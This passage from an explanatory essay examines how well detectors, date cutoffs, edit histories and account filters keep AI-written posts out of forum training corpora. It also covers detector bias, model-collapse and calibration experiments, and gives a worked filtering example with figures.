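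They recommend setting a separate threshold for each length and having the detector give no verdict where it catches too little. A forum with enough old posts could use them to set its own thresholds. In their simulations with a target false positive rate of 1%, the actual rate ranged from about 0% to 3.7% with 100 human examples, and from 0.5% to 1.8% with 1,000.

Reddit comments are hard to classify even when they are longer. Ibrahim and Zaki measured this with AUROC, the probability that a detector gives a random AI text a more machine-like score than a random human text. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. On posts of at least 200 characters, Fast-DetectGPT scored between 0.875 and 0.966, depending on which model wrote the AI text. On comments, it scored 0.794 for GPT-4o and between 0.552 and 0.664 for the other three models. Binoculars did better on comments, scoring between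 0.698 and 0.939, but its lowest score was for GLM-5.2, the newest model tested.

Comments may not be worth cleaning with such tools. Suppose 2% of a million comments are AI-written, in line with Pangram's browsing data for replies, and a detector catches 30% of them with a false positive rate of 5%. The developer would discard 49,000 human comments to lower the AI-written share from 2.0% to 1.5%.

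### Commercial detectors and their makers' claims

The best commercial detectors do much better than these on long English text. Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026), in *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, ran two of them on essays of 250 to 500 words from applicants to an American master's programme. On essays from the 2020 to 2022 admissions cycles, the yearly false positive rate was 0.1% to 0.3% for GPTZero's strictest "AI" label and 0.1% or less for Pangram's "AI" label. These figures may be slightly high, since the last deadline fell one day after ChatGPT's release and some of the flagged essays may have been written with it.

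The false-positive rates rose when the researchers also counted essays that the detectors labelled as a mix of human and AI writing. Pangram then wrongly flagged 1.4% to 2.8% of essays. A developer who wants to remove AI-edited drafts as well as raw chatbot output therefore loses more human writing.

Isley and colleagues could not measure sensitivity because they didn't know who had used AI. *Frontier models need only one text* (2026) reports that Pangram 4.1 caught 96.7% of fully AI-written documents with a false positive rate of 0.00%. At those rates, about 1% of the million-post collection would be AI-written after cleaning. The same study also found that more capable general-purpose language models were better at judging who had written a text. Detection may therefore improve as models do, though the models that write the posts will improve too.

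Detectors do worse on older or harder test texts. Visokay and colleagues' figures for the overlap between detectors imply that Pangram 4 caught about 87% of the English AI texts in RAID, a public test collection generated mostly by models from around 2023. It caught 71% of AI texts in other languages. If Pangram 4 caught 87% of AI posts and wrongly flagged roughly 1 in 10,000 human posts, as it did with old web pages, cleaning a million posts would wrongly remove only about 76 human posts but leave 31,000 AI-written ones, or 3.9% of what remained.

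| Detector | Text | Human text flagged | AI-written text caught | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binoculars | 100 tokens | about 5%, by design | 29% | Janga and Zhan |
| Binoculars | 200 tokens | about 5%, by design | 59% | Janga and Zhan |
| Open Pangram | English web pages; RAID | 4.5% | 72% | Visokay and colleagues |
| Pangram 4 | Web pages; RAID | 0.01% | about 87% | Visokay and colleagues |
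| Pangram 4.1 | Fully human or fully AI documents | 0.00% | 96.7% | *Frontier models need only one text* |
| GPTZero, strictest label | Application essays | 0.1% to 0.3% | unknown | Isley and colleagues |
| Pangram, "AI" label | Application essays | 0.1% or less | unknown | Isley and colleagues |

Vendors usually advertise a single accuracy figure. In its *Technical Report on the Pangram AI-Generated Text Classifier* (2024), Pangram claimed 99% accuracy and said that no competitor reached 95%. It put GPTZero's miss rate at 10% and Originality's false positive rate at 9%. An accuracy figure combines missed AI text with wrongly flagged human text, though the two errors affect a collection very differently, and it depends on the mix of texts in the vendor's test. The independent results support Pangram's claim that it flags very little human writing, but give less support to the idea that it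 misses only about 1% of AI text outside its own test.

Perfect results in small tests are weaker evidence than they seem. In *Synthetic Sources?* (2026), Pangram and GPTZero made no mistakes on 200 human texts and 200 recent AI texts, including AI-written Reddit posts. But a detector with a true false positive rate of 1% would have about a 13% chance of making no errors on 200 human texts, and at that rate it would discard 7,600 human posts from the million.

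People are less accurate than these tools. When Isley and colleagues asked five admissions officers to judge 100 essays, the officers' AUROC was 0.70. The researchers used GPTZero's labels as the correct answers, so the score measures how well the officers agreed with GPTZero. Moderators who read the same forum every day may do better, but nobody has tested them in the same way.

### Error rates by site and language

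A detector that suits one site may not suit another. Visokay and colleagues found that, on English web pages from before 2022, Binoculars wrongly flagged 3.0% of .com pages and 4.9% of .edu pages as AI-written, while Open Pangram wrongly flagged 5.2% of .com pages and 2.2% of .edu pages. Binoculars made more mistakes on the shortest pages (6.9%) than on the longest (1.3%), but Open Pangram flagged more of the longest pages than the shortest. A developer who chose a detector from one overall ranking could easily pick the wrong one for her forum.

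A detector may be useless in other languages. *Unchecked or Falsely Accused?* (2026) tested detectors on Kazakh. One widely downloaded program flagged 81.4% of human passages and generally gave human text more machine-like scores than AI text. A classifier trained on Kazakh ranked the texts almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.998, but its default threshold was in the wrong place, so it still flagged 7.6% of human passages. Any site that uses a detector has to check the threshold on its own text as well.

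Text that people and models write together is also difficult to classify. *'Your AI Text is not Mine'* (2026) collected texts that people had written with a model's help and found that no detector was consistently the best. Visokay and colleagues used these texts to compare detectors at different shares of AI-generated words. Binoculars flagged fewer than half of the documents that were more than three-quarters AI-generated. The Pangram detectors flagged at least a quarter of the documents that were less than a quarter AI-generated. Those flags are mistakes only if the developer wants to keep human essays that contain a few machine-written sentences.

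She could run two detectors and discard whatever either one flags. On the RAID texts, Open Pangram and Binoculars each caught about 72%. Together they caught 87%, rather than the 92% expected if their misses were unrelated, because they tended to miss the same texts. Their false alarms on old web pages hardly overlapped, so together they would discard about 7% of human pages. On the million posts, adding Binoculars to Open Pangram would lower the remaining AI-written share from 8.5% to 4.3% and increase the human posts lost from about 34,000 to 56,000.

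### The theoretical limit

Better engineering can't always solve these problems. In *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* (2023), Sadasivan and colleagues proved that for any detector,

AUROC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2

Here TV is the total variation distance between human and AI text. It is the largest difference, across all sets of possible texts, between the chance that a human text falls in the set and the chance that an AI text does. It is 0 if people and models produce each text equally often and 1 if they never produce the same text.

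The texts that a detector flags are one such set, so the detector's sensitivity can exceed its false positive rate by at most TV. Applying this limit at every threshold gives the bound on the AUROC. If TV is 0.2, the AUROC is at most 0.5 + 0.2 − 0.02 = 0.68. A detector with a false positive rate of 1% could then catch at most 21% of AI text, and removing the posts it flags would at best lower the AI-written share of the million posts from 24% to 20%.

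The total variation distance (TV) between human and AI forum posts is unknown, but existing detectors show that TV is not always small. Binoculars caught 59% of AI passages at 200 tokens while flagging about 5% of human ones, so TV for those passages must be at least about 0.5. Its poor results at 10 tokens don't show that TV is small at that length, because a better detector might find differences that Binoculars misses. The limit that TV places on detectors will matter more if models come to write more like people. It also matters for very short posts, since a person and a model can easily write the same ten words.

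### Judging accounts instead of comments

Chakraborty and colleagues (2024) replied in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* that a detector can succeed even when TV is small, if it has enough samples from the same source. Suppose a detector flags 60% of AI-written posts and 40% of human ones, which is consistent with a TV of 0.2. It is nearly useless on a single post. But if a moderator suspects every account with more than half its posts flagged, she will catch about 85% of AI accounts with 25 posts each and wrongly suspect 15% of human ones. With 100 posts per account, she will catch 97% and wrongly suspect about 2%.

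This is a reason to judge accounts rather than single comments. That approach may suit Reddit, where La Cava and colleagues found that machine-generated comments often came from a small fraction of users.

The calculation assumes that an account's posts are either all human or all AI-written. If someone uses a chatbot for one post in ten, the weak detector will flag 42% of her posts instead of 40%. A moderator would need around 10,000 of her posts to distinguish her from someone who never uses a chatbot, with error rates of about 2% in each direction. Chakraborty and colleagues' argument therefore works well for bots but much less well for long-standing members who occasionally paste in a chatbot's answer.

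Combining a detector's results across one person's posts assumes that its mistakes on those posts are unrelated. If the detector mistakes someone's usual style for AI writing, it will misclassify many of their posts, and more posts will only make the wrong conclusion look more certain. Comparing their recent posts with those they wrote before ChatGPT would help, but newcomers have no such posts.

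If a moderator suspects anyone with a single flagged post, the false positive rate is higher per person than per post. Isley and colleagues counted an essay as flagged if Pangram labelled it "AI" or "mixed", and found yearly false positive rates of 1.4% to 2.8% per essay. The rates rose to between 6.3% and 11.9% per applicant when they counted every applicant with at least one flagged essay among the five submitted.

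### Whose writing detectors discard

An average false positive rate can hide large differences between groups of writers. In 2023 Liang and colleagues found that several detectors were more likely to flag essays by non-native English speakers. Chambers and Kelley explain that such writing often has low perplexity, meaning that a language model can predict it easily, and that detectors use low perplexity as a sign of AI writing. Turnitin, which sells a detector, replied that its own product showed the difference only in texts shorter than its recommended minimum of 300 words.

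Isley and colleagues found no evidence that GPTZero wrongly flagged international applicants, or those who had taken an English test, more often than others. This is encouraging, but the essays were carefully prepared and several hundred words long. Janga and Zhan cite a 2026 study in which Park and colleagues ran 13 detectors on academic writing by non-native speakers and others. False positive rates ranged from 0% to 100%, and the style of editing affected the results. The bias that Liang and colleagues found is therefore not a fixed property of all detectors. A forum with many members who write in a second language would have to test its own detector, especially on short comments.

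Chambers and Kelley investigated complaints that detectors mistake autistic people's writing for AI. They compared about 60,000 Reddit posts from boards for autistic people and from general boards with similar personal stories. The detector flagged 1.9% of posts from the autism boards and 1.5% of the others. After they allowed for post length, predictability and other features, the odds of a flag were 25% higher for the autism boards. When they cut the posts to 300 words, the detector flagged 1.7% and 1.2%, and the odds were 50% higher for the autism boards.

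The researchers used only one detector, which OpenAI released in 2019 to recognise its GPT-2 model, so the result may not apply to current tools. They also inferred who was autistic from where people posted, which probably made the difference look smaller than it is. But some of the posts were written after ChatGPT's release, so a few flags could be correct. A gap of half a percentage point would hardly change a training corpus, but it would matter to people whose posts a site rejects automatically.

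Detectors might also wrongly flag posts from communities that value calibrated reasoning. Members qualify their claims, define their terms and set out arguments in orderly lists, as chatbots do. If detectors flag careful, hedged, structured prose more often than other human writing, cleaning would remove some of the text that developers most want. This is conjecture, since none of these studies compared hedged human prose with unhedged.

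The indirect evidence is mixed. In Janga and Zhan's tests at 50 tokens, the log-probability detector flagged 13.2% of human passages from Wikipedia and 0.8% from news articles, using the same threshold. Binoculars made more mistakes on university and government pages than on commercial ones, which also suggests that formal prose is at risk of being misclassified. But Open Pangram made fewer mistakes on the university and government pages, and Chambers and Kelley found that neither longer sentences nor more uniform ones affected the chance of a flag. None of the text tested closely resembles LessWrong posts. Researchers could test the effect of hedging directly by sorting a forum's old human posts by how heavily they hedge and comparing the shares that a detector flags.

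Even if the conjecture is true, the effect on the collection may be small. Suppose a tenth of the 760,000 human posts are heavily hedged, and the detector flags 5% of those and about 0.6% of the rest, so that its overall false positive rate is still 1%. Half of the 7,600 discarded posts would then be heavily hedged, but such posts would still make up 9.6% of the remaining human posts. People who write heavily hedged posts would notice the difference more than the developer would, since someone who had written 40 of them could expect the detector to flag two.

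## What a date cutoff preserves and what it loses

A developer can avoid a detector's mistakes by keeping only text that existed before people could easily have a chatbot write it. The usual cutoff is 30 November 2022, the day of ChatGPT's release. Any earlier text passes, whether it is a heavily hedged essay, a joke, or a post by someone writing in a second language.

### Old steel and old text

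Advocates of a cutoff compare text written before it to steel made before the first atomic test in July 1945. Fallout contaminated metals made after that date, so makers of sensitive medical and technical equipment looked for older metal (The Register, 2025). *The New Pre-Nuclear Steel* (2025) credits John Graham-Cumming, former chief technology officer of the internet company Cloudflare, with exploring the same idea for writing from before ChatGPT.

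The comparison with pre-nuclear steel fits the contamination better than the remedy. According to Lab News' *Epochs of contamination*, scientists needed fairly little old steel, much of it from sunken ships, and modern steelmaking produces clean metal. Electronic Design's *Why Pre-Nuclear Steel Matters for Ultra-Sensitive Radiation Detectors* adds that custom stainless steel and titanium can now replace salvaged steel. Nobody has an equally dependable way to certify that new writing is human. Developers can copy old text without using it up, but unlike steel, it goes out of date.

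The wordfreq database recorded how often people used words in more than 40 languages, drawing on sources that included Wikipedia and Reddit, 404 Media reported. Its data end in 2021. In *Why wordfreq will not be updated*, the database's creator, Robyn Speer, doubted that anyone had reliable information about how people had used language since then. One of her examples was "delve", which ChatGPT used so much that the word's overall frequency rose about tenfold.

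Word counts are unusually sensitive to contamination. If a model uses a word 100 times as often as people do, the word's frequency doubles once models write 1% of the text. Speer also stopped because Reddit had ended its public archives and begun selling access, and because she no longer wanted to do work that people might confuse with generative AI.

### Where to set the date

Programs could write plausible paragraphs before ChatGPT. OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019 and GPT-3 in 2020, and removed the waiting list for GPT-3 in November 2021. In 2019, bots running on GPT-2 were replying to one another on the subreddit r/SubSimulatorGPT2. A developer who kept all of Reddit up to November 2022 would also keep their posts.

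An earlier cutoff excludes more human-written text. If a forum has received the same number of posts every month since January 2010, moving the cutoff from the end of November 2022 to the end of 2021 loses 7% of the posts. Moving it to the end of January 2019, just before GPT-2, loses 30%.

Moving the cutoff back to 2019 would probably gain little. Visokay and colleagues estimated that the AI-written share of the web rose by only 0.2 percentage points a year between January 2019 and February 2023. Their estimates for 2019 itself ranged from 0.8% to 4.9% across the tiers of domains, which is implausibly high for a year when few people had access to a capable model. Much of that is probably detector error that the correction failed to remove, so the method can't show whether the true share in early 2022 was 0.1% or 1%. The commercial detector flagged almost none of the old pages, which suggests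 the lower figure, provided it can recognise text written by GPT-2 and GPT-3.

The end of 2021 is a sensible cutoff for a human baseline, and Visokay and colleagues used it for theirs. For training a model, eleven more months of posts are probably worth the slight extra risk. Neither cutoff guarantees good writing. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues point out in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024) that people in content farms and troll farms were filling the web with misleading text long before language models could.

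### A date for each version

A page from 2014 can contain a paragraph that a chatbot wrote last week, so the cutoff must apply to the exact words as they stood at a known time. A date printed on the page isn't enough, since many blogs let authors enter any date.

A date cutoff is easy to apply to Wikipedia because the site saves each edit as a separate revision with a timestamp. A program can request the last revision of every article and discussion page before the cutoff. It should take the stored source text, because the site displays old revisions with current templates, which are pieces of text that many articles share. Articles that administrators have deleted are missing from the public history.

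Users can edit each other's answers on Stack Exchange without changing the creation date, so an answer dated 2013 could have been reworded with a chatbot in 2025. Stack Exchange periodically releases its public content as a data dump. The main file contains only the latest wording, but a separate history file contains earlier versions with their dates. The dump also dates votes, so anyone who ranks answers by score, as LLaMA's developers did, can exclude votes cast after the cutoff, some of which may be for the reworded version.

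Reddit shows when someone last edited a comment but not what it said before, so a developer collecting comments today could keep only those that haven't been edited since the cutoff. Pushshift, an independent archive, copied posts and comments in bulk until Reddit restricted its access in 2023. Its files preserve the wording at the time of copying, so the developer needs to check when each comment was copied as well as when it was posted. The files also contain comments that people have since deleted and may not want in a training set.

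LessWrong holds an annual review of posts from an earlier year and encourages authors to improve them, so some of its best-known essays are among the most likely to have changed. Its software stores numbered versions of posts, but a program that downloads the ordinary page gets only the latest version. For comments, and for posts with no stored version from before the cutoff, the developer needs a copy someone else made at the time.

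Common Crawl and the Internet Archive hold dated copies of web pages. Each Common Crawl snapshot in Visokay and colleagues' sample typically covers about 13 days. A page in a 2021 snapshot can't contain edits made after it was captured, whatever date it displays. Both archives hold only pages their crawlers visited, and a capture from March doesn't include a reply posted in April.

| Source | What it preserves | Can a developer recover the old wording? |
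|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia history | Every public revision, with its time | Yes, except for deleted pages |
| Stack Exchange data dump | Edits to questions and answers, with dates | Yes, except for deleted posts |
| Reddit today | Latest wording and time of last edit | Only if nobody has edited it since |
| Pushshift files | Wording when Pushshift copied it | Yes, if the copy predates the cutoff |
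| LessWrong | Numbered versions of posts | Often for posts; comments need an outside copy |
| Common Crawl, Internet Archive | The page on the day of capture | Yes, for pages captured before the cutoff |

### What the cutoff loses

A corpus that ends in November 2022 contains no reactions to later events, and this gap is widest in discussions of AI. LessWrong members had argued about advanced AI for more than a decade by then, but nobody in the corpus had used ChatGPT or lost a forecasting tournament to a bot. A model trained only on those arguments would learn careful reasoning about mostly hypothetical systems.

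The corpus contains no forecasts on questions that opened after the cutoff, but it can include the outcomes of earlier questions. If a user gave an event a 70% chance in October 2022 and the question resolved in 2024, the developer can add the result without including any prose written after the cutoff.

A model trained on newer text elsewhere may have already learned how the old questions turned out. Suppose a developer trains it to forecast events from 2020 and rewards low Brier scores. A correct judgement that an event has a 70% chance scores 0.21 on average, while a memorised answer scores 0. Training then rewards memorisation and expressions of certainty instead of calibrated reasoning. The developer could avoid this by starting from a model whose own training data end before the questions opened. She could also use the old comments only as examples of how people reason, though a model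 that has memorised the outcomes may still learn to favour arguments that happened to come out right.

The stock of old text is also fixed, while developers' demand for text keeps growing. Meta trained its first LLaMA models on 1.4 trillion tokens and Llama 3 on 15 trillion (Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2024, *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*). A forum archive that stops in 2022 makes up a smaller part of each larger training set unless developers repeat it. Companies that collected the archives early have what Shumailov and colleagues call a "first mover advantage", because others may now have to pay for the same posts or do without them.

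### The model-collapse experiments

Much of the worry about AI-written training data comes from experiments on model collapse, in which models trained on other models' output get worse from one generation to the next. Shumailov and colleagues took a small language model, OPT-125m, and trained it further on Wikipedia articles. They then gave it each block of 64 tokens from those articles and had it write the next 64. They trained the next model on this output instead of the original articles, and repeated the process for later generations.

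The measure of performance was perplexity. A perplexity of 20 means a model is as unsure of the next token as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely ones. Perplexity on the original articles rose from 20 to 28 over the generations. By the ninth generation, a prompt about medieval church towers produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours.

Rare text disappears first. If one sentence in 1,000 has the form "I was wrong about this, and here is why", a random sample of 1,000 sentences has a 37% chance of containing none. A model trained only on a sample with none would have no example of the form to reproduce. In the experiment, the researchers probably sped up this loss by using beam search, which looks for highly likely continuations.

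A second version of the experiment kept a random 10% of the original articles in every generation, and performance fell only slightly. That result is more relevant to forums, because a developer who adds new posts to an old archive still has the old posts.

Gerstgrasser and colleagues tested this case. They trained models of 9 million to 125 million parameters on short children's stories, then had each generation of models write as many new stories as the original collection contained. When the new stories replaced the old ones, the models' errors on unseen stories grew. When the researchers added the new stories to the old ones, errors stayed the same or fell. The larger size of the combined collection doesn't fully explain this result, because models trained on equally large collections of only machine-written stories still got worse, though more slowly.

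They explained the difference with a simpler model that fits a straight-line relationship to noisy data. Each generation introduces an error. If new data replace old data, every error counts in full, so after n generations the total is n times the first error. If data accumulate, the i-th generation's contribution shrinks to 1/i², and the total cannot exceed

1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + … = π²/6 ≈ 1.64

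times the first error. After ten generations the total is 10 with replacement and at most 1.55 with accumulation. For an equally large but purely synthetic collection the contributions shrink only as 1/i. They add up to 2.93 after ten generations and keep growing.

GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the children's stories that served as real data. The experiment therefore shows that accumulation keeps models close to the text they started from, but it doesn't test whether accumulation preserves features of human writing. Neither study measured whether a model's confidence matched its accuracy.

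### Mixtures, and what they do to confidence

Research in 2025 and 2026 has mostly examined how much synthetic text a training mixture can contain. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) cites a result by Bertrand and colleagues that models avoid collapse if the original data stay in the mixture and the synthetic share is small. *From Collapse to Improvement* (Bakshi and Chakraborty, 2026) proves that, under certain conditions, models can even recover the true distribution when nobody separates real text from synthetic. Each round must include fresh real text, though its share can shrink over time. Developers can also change the training method. *ForTIFAI* (2025) reports that a model tolerates over 2.3 times as much synthetic data before collapse begins if, during training, it skips tokens it already predicts with high confidence.

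Given these results, a few thousand chatbot posts in a large archive are unlikely to cause model collapse. But a model trained on that archive could still become worse at judging how sure to be.

*Characterizing Model Behavior Under Synthetic Data Training* (Du, Wu et al., 2025) claims that calibration gets worse before accuracy does. It reports that when 30% of the training data were synthetic, the gap between confidence and accuracy on maths problems grew from 8 to 14 points, while accuracy only fell from 24.1% to 23.8%. Elsewhere, the paper gives the accuracy in that condition as 19.3%. If the lower figure is right, accuracy had already fallen by a fifth, so the worsening calibration gave no early warning.

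*Temperature, Not Knowledge* (Sumit, Jahan and Sadeque, 2026) tested the same idea and found support for it in one of three runs; the other two were inconclusive. The experiment is more informative about what does change. The researchers had a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, answer 3,000 trivia questions, trained it on its own answers, and repeated this for five rounds. They tested it on 600 multiple-choice questions, using the probability it gave its chosen option as its confidence. The model started out very overconfident, so they rescaled its confidence to match its accuracy before tracking changes.

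Accuracy fell only from 57.3% to 56.7%, but confidence ended about 5 points too high. Among the fifth of answers the model was most confident in, the share that were correct fell from 86.7% to 80.0%. A developer can fix general overconfidence by rescaling again, but rescaling does much less to fix the increase in wrong answers among the model's most confident ones.

Most of the overconfidence came from training on each answer twice, and the rest came from a sampling method that drops unlikely words. Without either, the model's certainty about the answers it generated did not change. This suggests that removing duplicate posts may help protect calibration, since a model would otherwise train five times on a chatbot answer that appears on five sites.

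Replacing half of the model's answers with the dataset's reference answers, the usual defence against collapse, overcorrected, leaving confidence 19 points too low. The model's most confident answers stayed about as reliable as before, though, and rescaling removed most of the error. The reference answers were short trivia answers rather than hedged human prose, so this result is weak evidence about the effect of adding forum posts.

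None of these experiments measured hedging in words. To do that, researchers could train copies of a model on forum posts with 0%, 5% and 20% AI-written text and check how often the claims each copy labels "probable" turn out to be true.

### How clean is clean enough

The value of a date cutoff depends on what the developer wants the corpus for. A forum with 100 million tokens would make up less than 0.001% of a 15-trillion-token training set. If models wrote a tenth of the forum's posts, the effect would be negligible compared with that of AI-written text from the rest of the web.

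The same share matters more if she uses the forum to teach a model to hedge. In the earlier invented forum, if 5% of the posts came from models whose hedges were unrelated to accuracy, the 30-point accuracy gap between "I'm sure" and "I think" would narrow to 28.5 points, which she could probably accept.

Measuring a detector's errors requires much cleaner text. Suppose a detector has a false positive rate of 1% and a sensitivity of 70%, and 1% of the supposedly human posts are AI-written. It will flag 1.7% of those posts, so the developer will overestimate the detector's false positive rate by more than two-thirds.

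Cleaning can also remove too much text. In *SynthSentry*, Myakala and Namburi (2026) estimated contamination for a whole collection from its vocabulary, its rare phrases and how much its predictability varied. In a small training test, they found no loss of accuracy from the synthetic text, but they found a risk of harm from removing more text than was contaminated.

### Adding newer posts

A developer who needs writing from after 2022 has to infer who wrote it. *Learning from Synthetic Data* (2026) includes this uncertainty in its mathematical setting, in which nobody can be sure where any single example came from.

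A reader could start with accounts that had long records before 2022. An account with 200 posts by then is very unlikely to be a new bot, and its old posts provide a sample of the author's own style. But the author may since have sold the account or started using a chatbot. Neel Nanda, for example, was an established LessWrong author when he described dictating drafts to Gemini. The cutoff also excludes everyone who joined later, including many people who came to discuss the new models.

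She can also delete labelled blocks, though this removes only text that authors admit came from a model.

Digital signatures could establish where a text came from. An author's software reduces the text to a short fingerprint and signs it with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can then check that the holder of the secret key signed exactly those words, because changing any of them breaks the match. The signature doesn't show that the author composed them, since she can sign a pasted AI answer just as easily. Fingerprints are more useful for proving a text's age. If a forum had published fingerprints of all its posts in November 2022, a developer could confirm today that a post's wording hadn't changed since. AI companies could also help by sharing what they know about their models' output, and Shumailov and colleagues suggest this kind of coordination.

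With proof of personhood, an organisation checks once that somebody is a real person and gives her a credential, which a site can accept without learning her name. If each person gets only one credential, nobody can easily run a thousand accounts. But a verified person can still paste in a chatbot's reply, as she could under Reddit's plan to verify users.

A detector can then look for AI-written posts that these checks missed. It will probably do worse than its published tests suggest, because experienced members have edited some of those posts.

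### A worked example

In a hypothetical forum, 500,000 posts date from before the cutoff and 300,000 from after it. Models wrote 250 of the older posts. Since the cutoff, people have edited 20,000 of the others, and in 2,000 of those a chatbot changed enough of the wording to make the post AI-written. A developer who filters by the date on each page keeps all 2,250 AI-written posts. If she filters by version instead, she can restore the pre-cutoff wording of 15,000 edited posts but must drop the other 5,000, which no archive preserved. That leaves 495,000 posts, of which 250 are AI-written.

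Models wrote 45,000 of the newer posts. A third of these carry labels or come from declared bots, so a program can remove them without losing any human writing. The developer then keeps only accounts with long records, which wrote 40% of the human posts and 10% of the unlabelled AI-written ones. Finally, she runs a detector that catches half of the remaining AI-written posts and wrongly flags 1% of the human ones.

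| Posts kept | AI-written | Human-written | AI-written share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old posts, by page date | 2,250 | 497,750 | 0.45% |
| Old posts, by version date | 250 | 494,750 | 0.05% |
| All newer posts | 45,000 | 255,000 | 15.0% |
| After removing labelled AI text | 30,000 | 255,000 | 10.5% |
| After keeping long-standing accounts | 3,000 | 102,000 | 2.9% |
| After running the detector | 1,500 | 100,980 | 1.5% |

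The account filter removes more AI-written posts than the detector does, but it also discards far more human posts, 153,000 compared with 1,020. Signatures don't change these figures, because they would not show which posts a model wrote.

Requiring proof of personhood instead of a long record would keep more newcomers. Suppose undeclared bots wrote 12,000 of the 30,000 unlabelled AI-written posts and people pasted in the other 18,000. If verified members posted 80% of the human-written posts and 80% of the pasted ones, 204,000 human-written posts and 14,400 AI-written ones remain. Running the detector on these leaves an AI-written share of 3.4%. The developer has twice as much recent human writing as before, but the AI-written share has more than doubled.

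She would not know any of these shares in practice. If long-standing members had written 6,000 of the unlabelled AI posts instead of 3,000, the final share would be 2.9% rather than 1.5%. If the detector also caught only 20% of them, the share would be 4.5%. Neither assumption affects the estimate for the old posts.

If she combined the old and newer posts, only 0.3% of the collection would be AI-written, but that average would hide the fact that she can check the age of the old posts and must rely on guesses about people's habits for the newer ones. She should therefore store the two groups separately and record each post's version date and the checks it passed. Someone measuring a detector's false positive rate could then use only the old posts, while someone studying how people reason about current AI could use the newer ones and accept the greater uncertainty.
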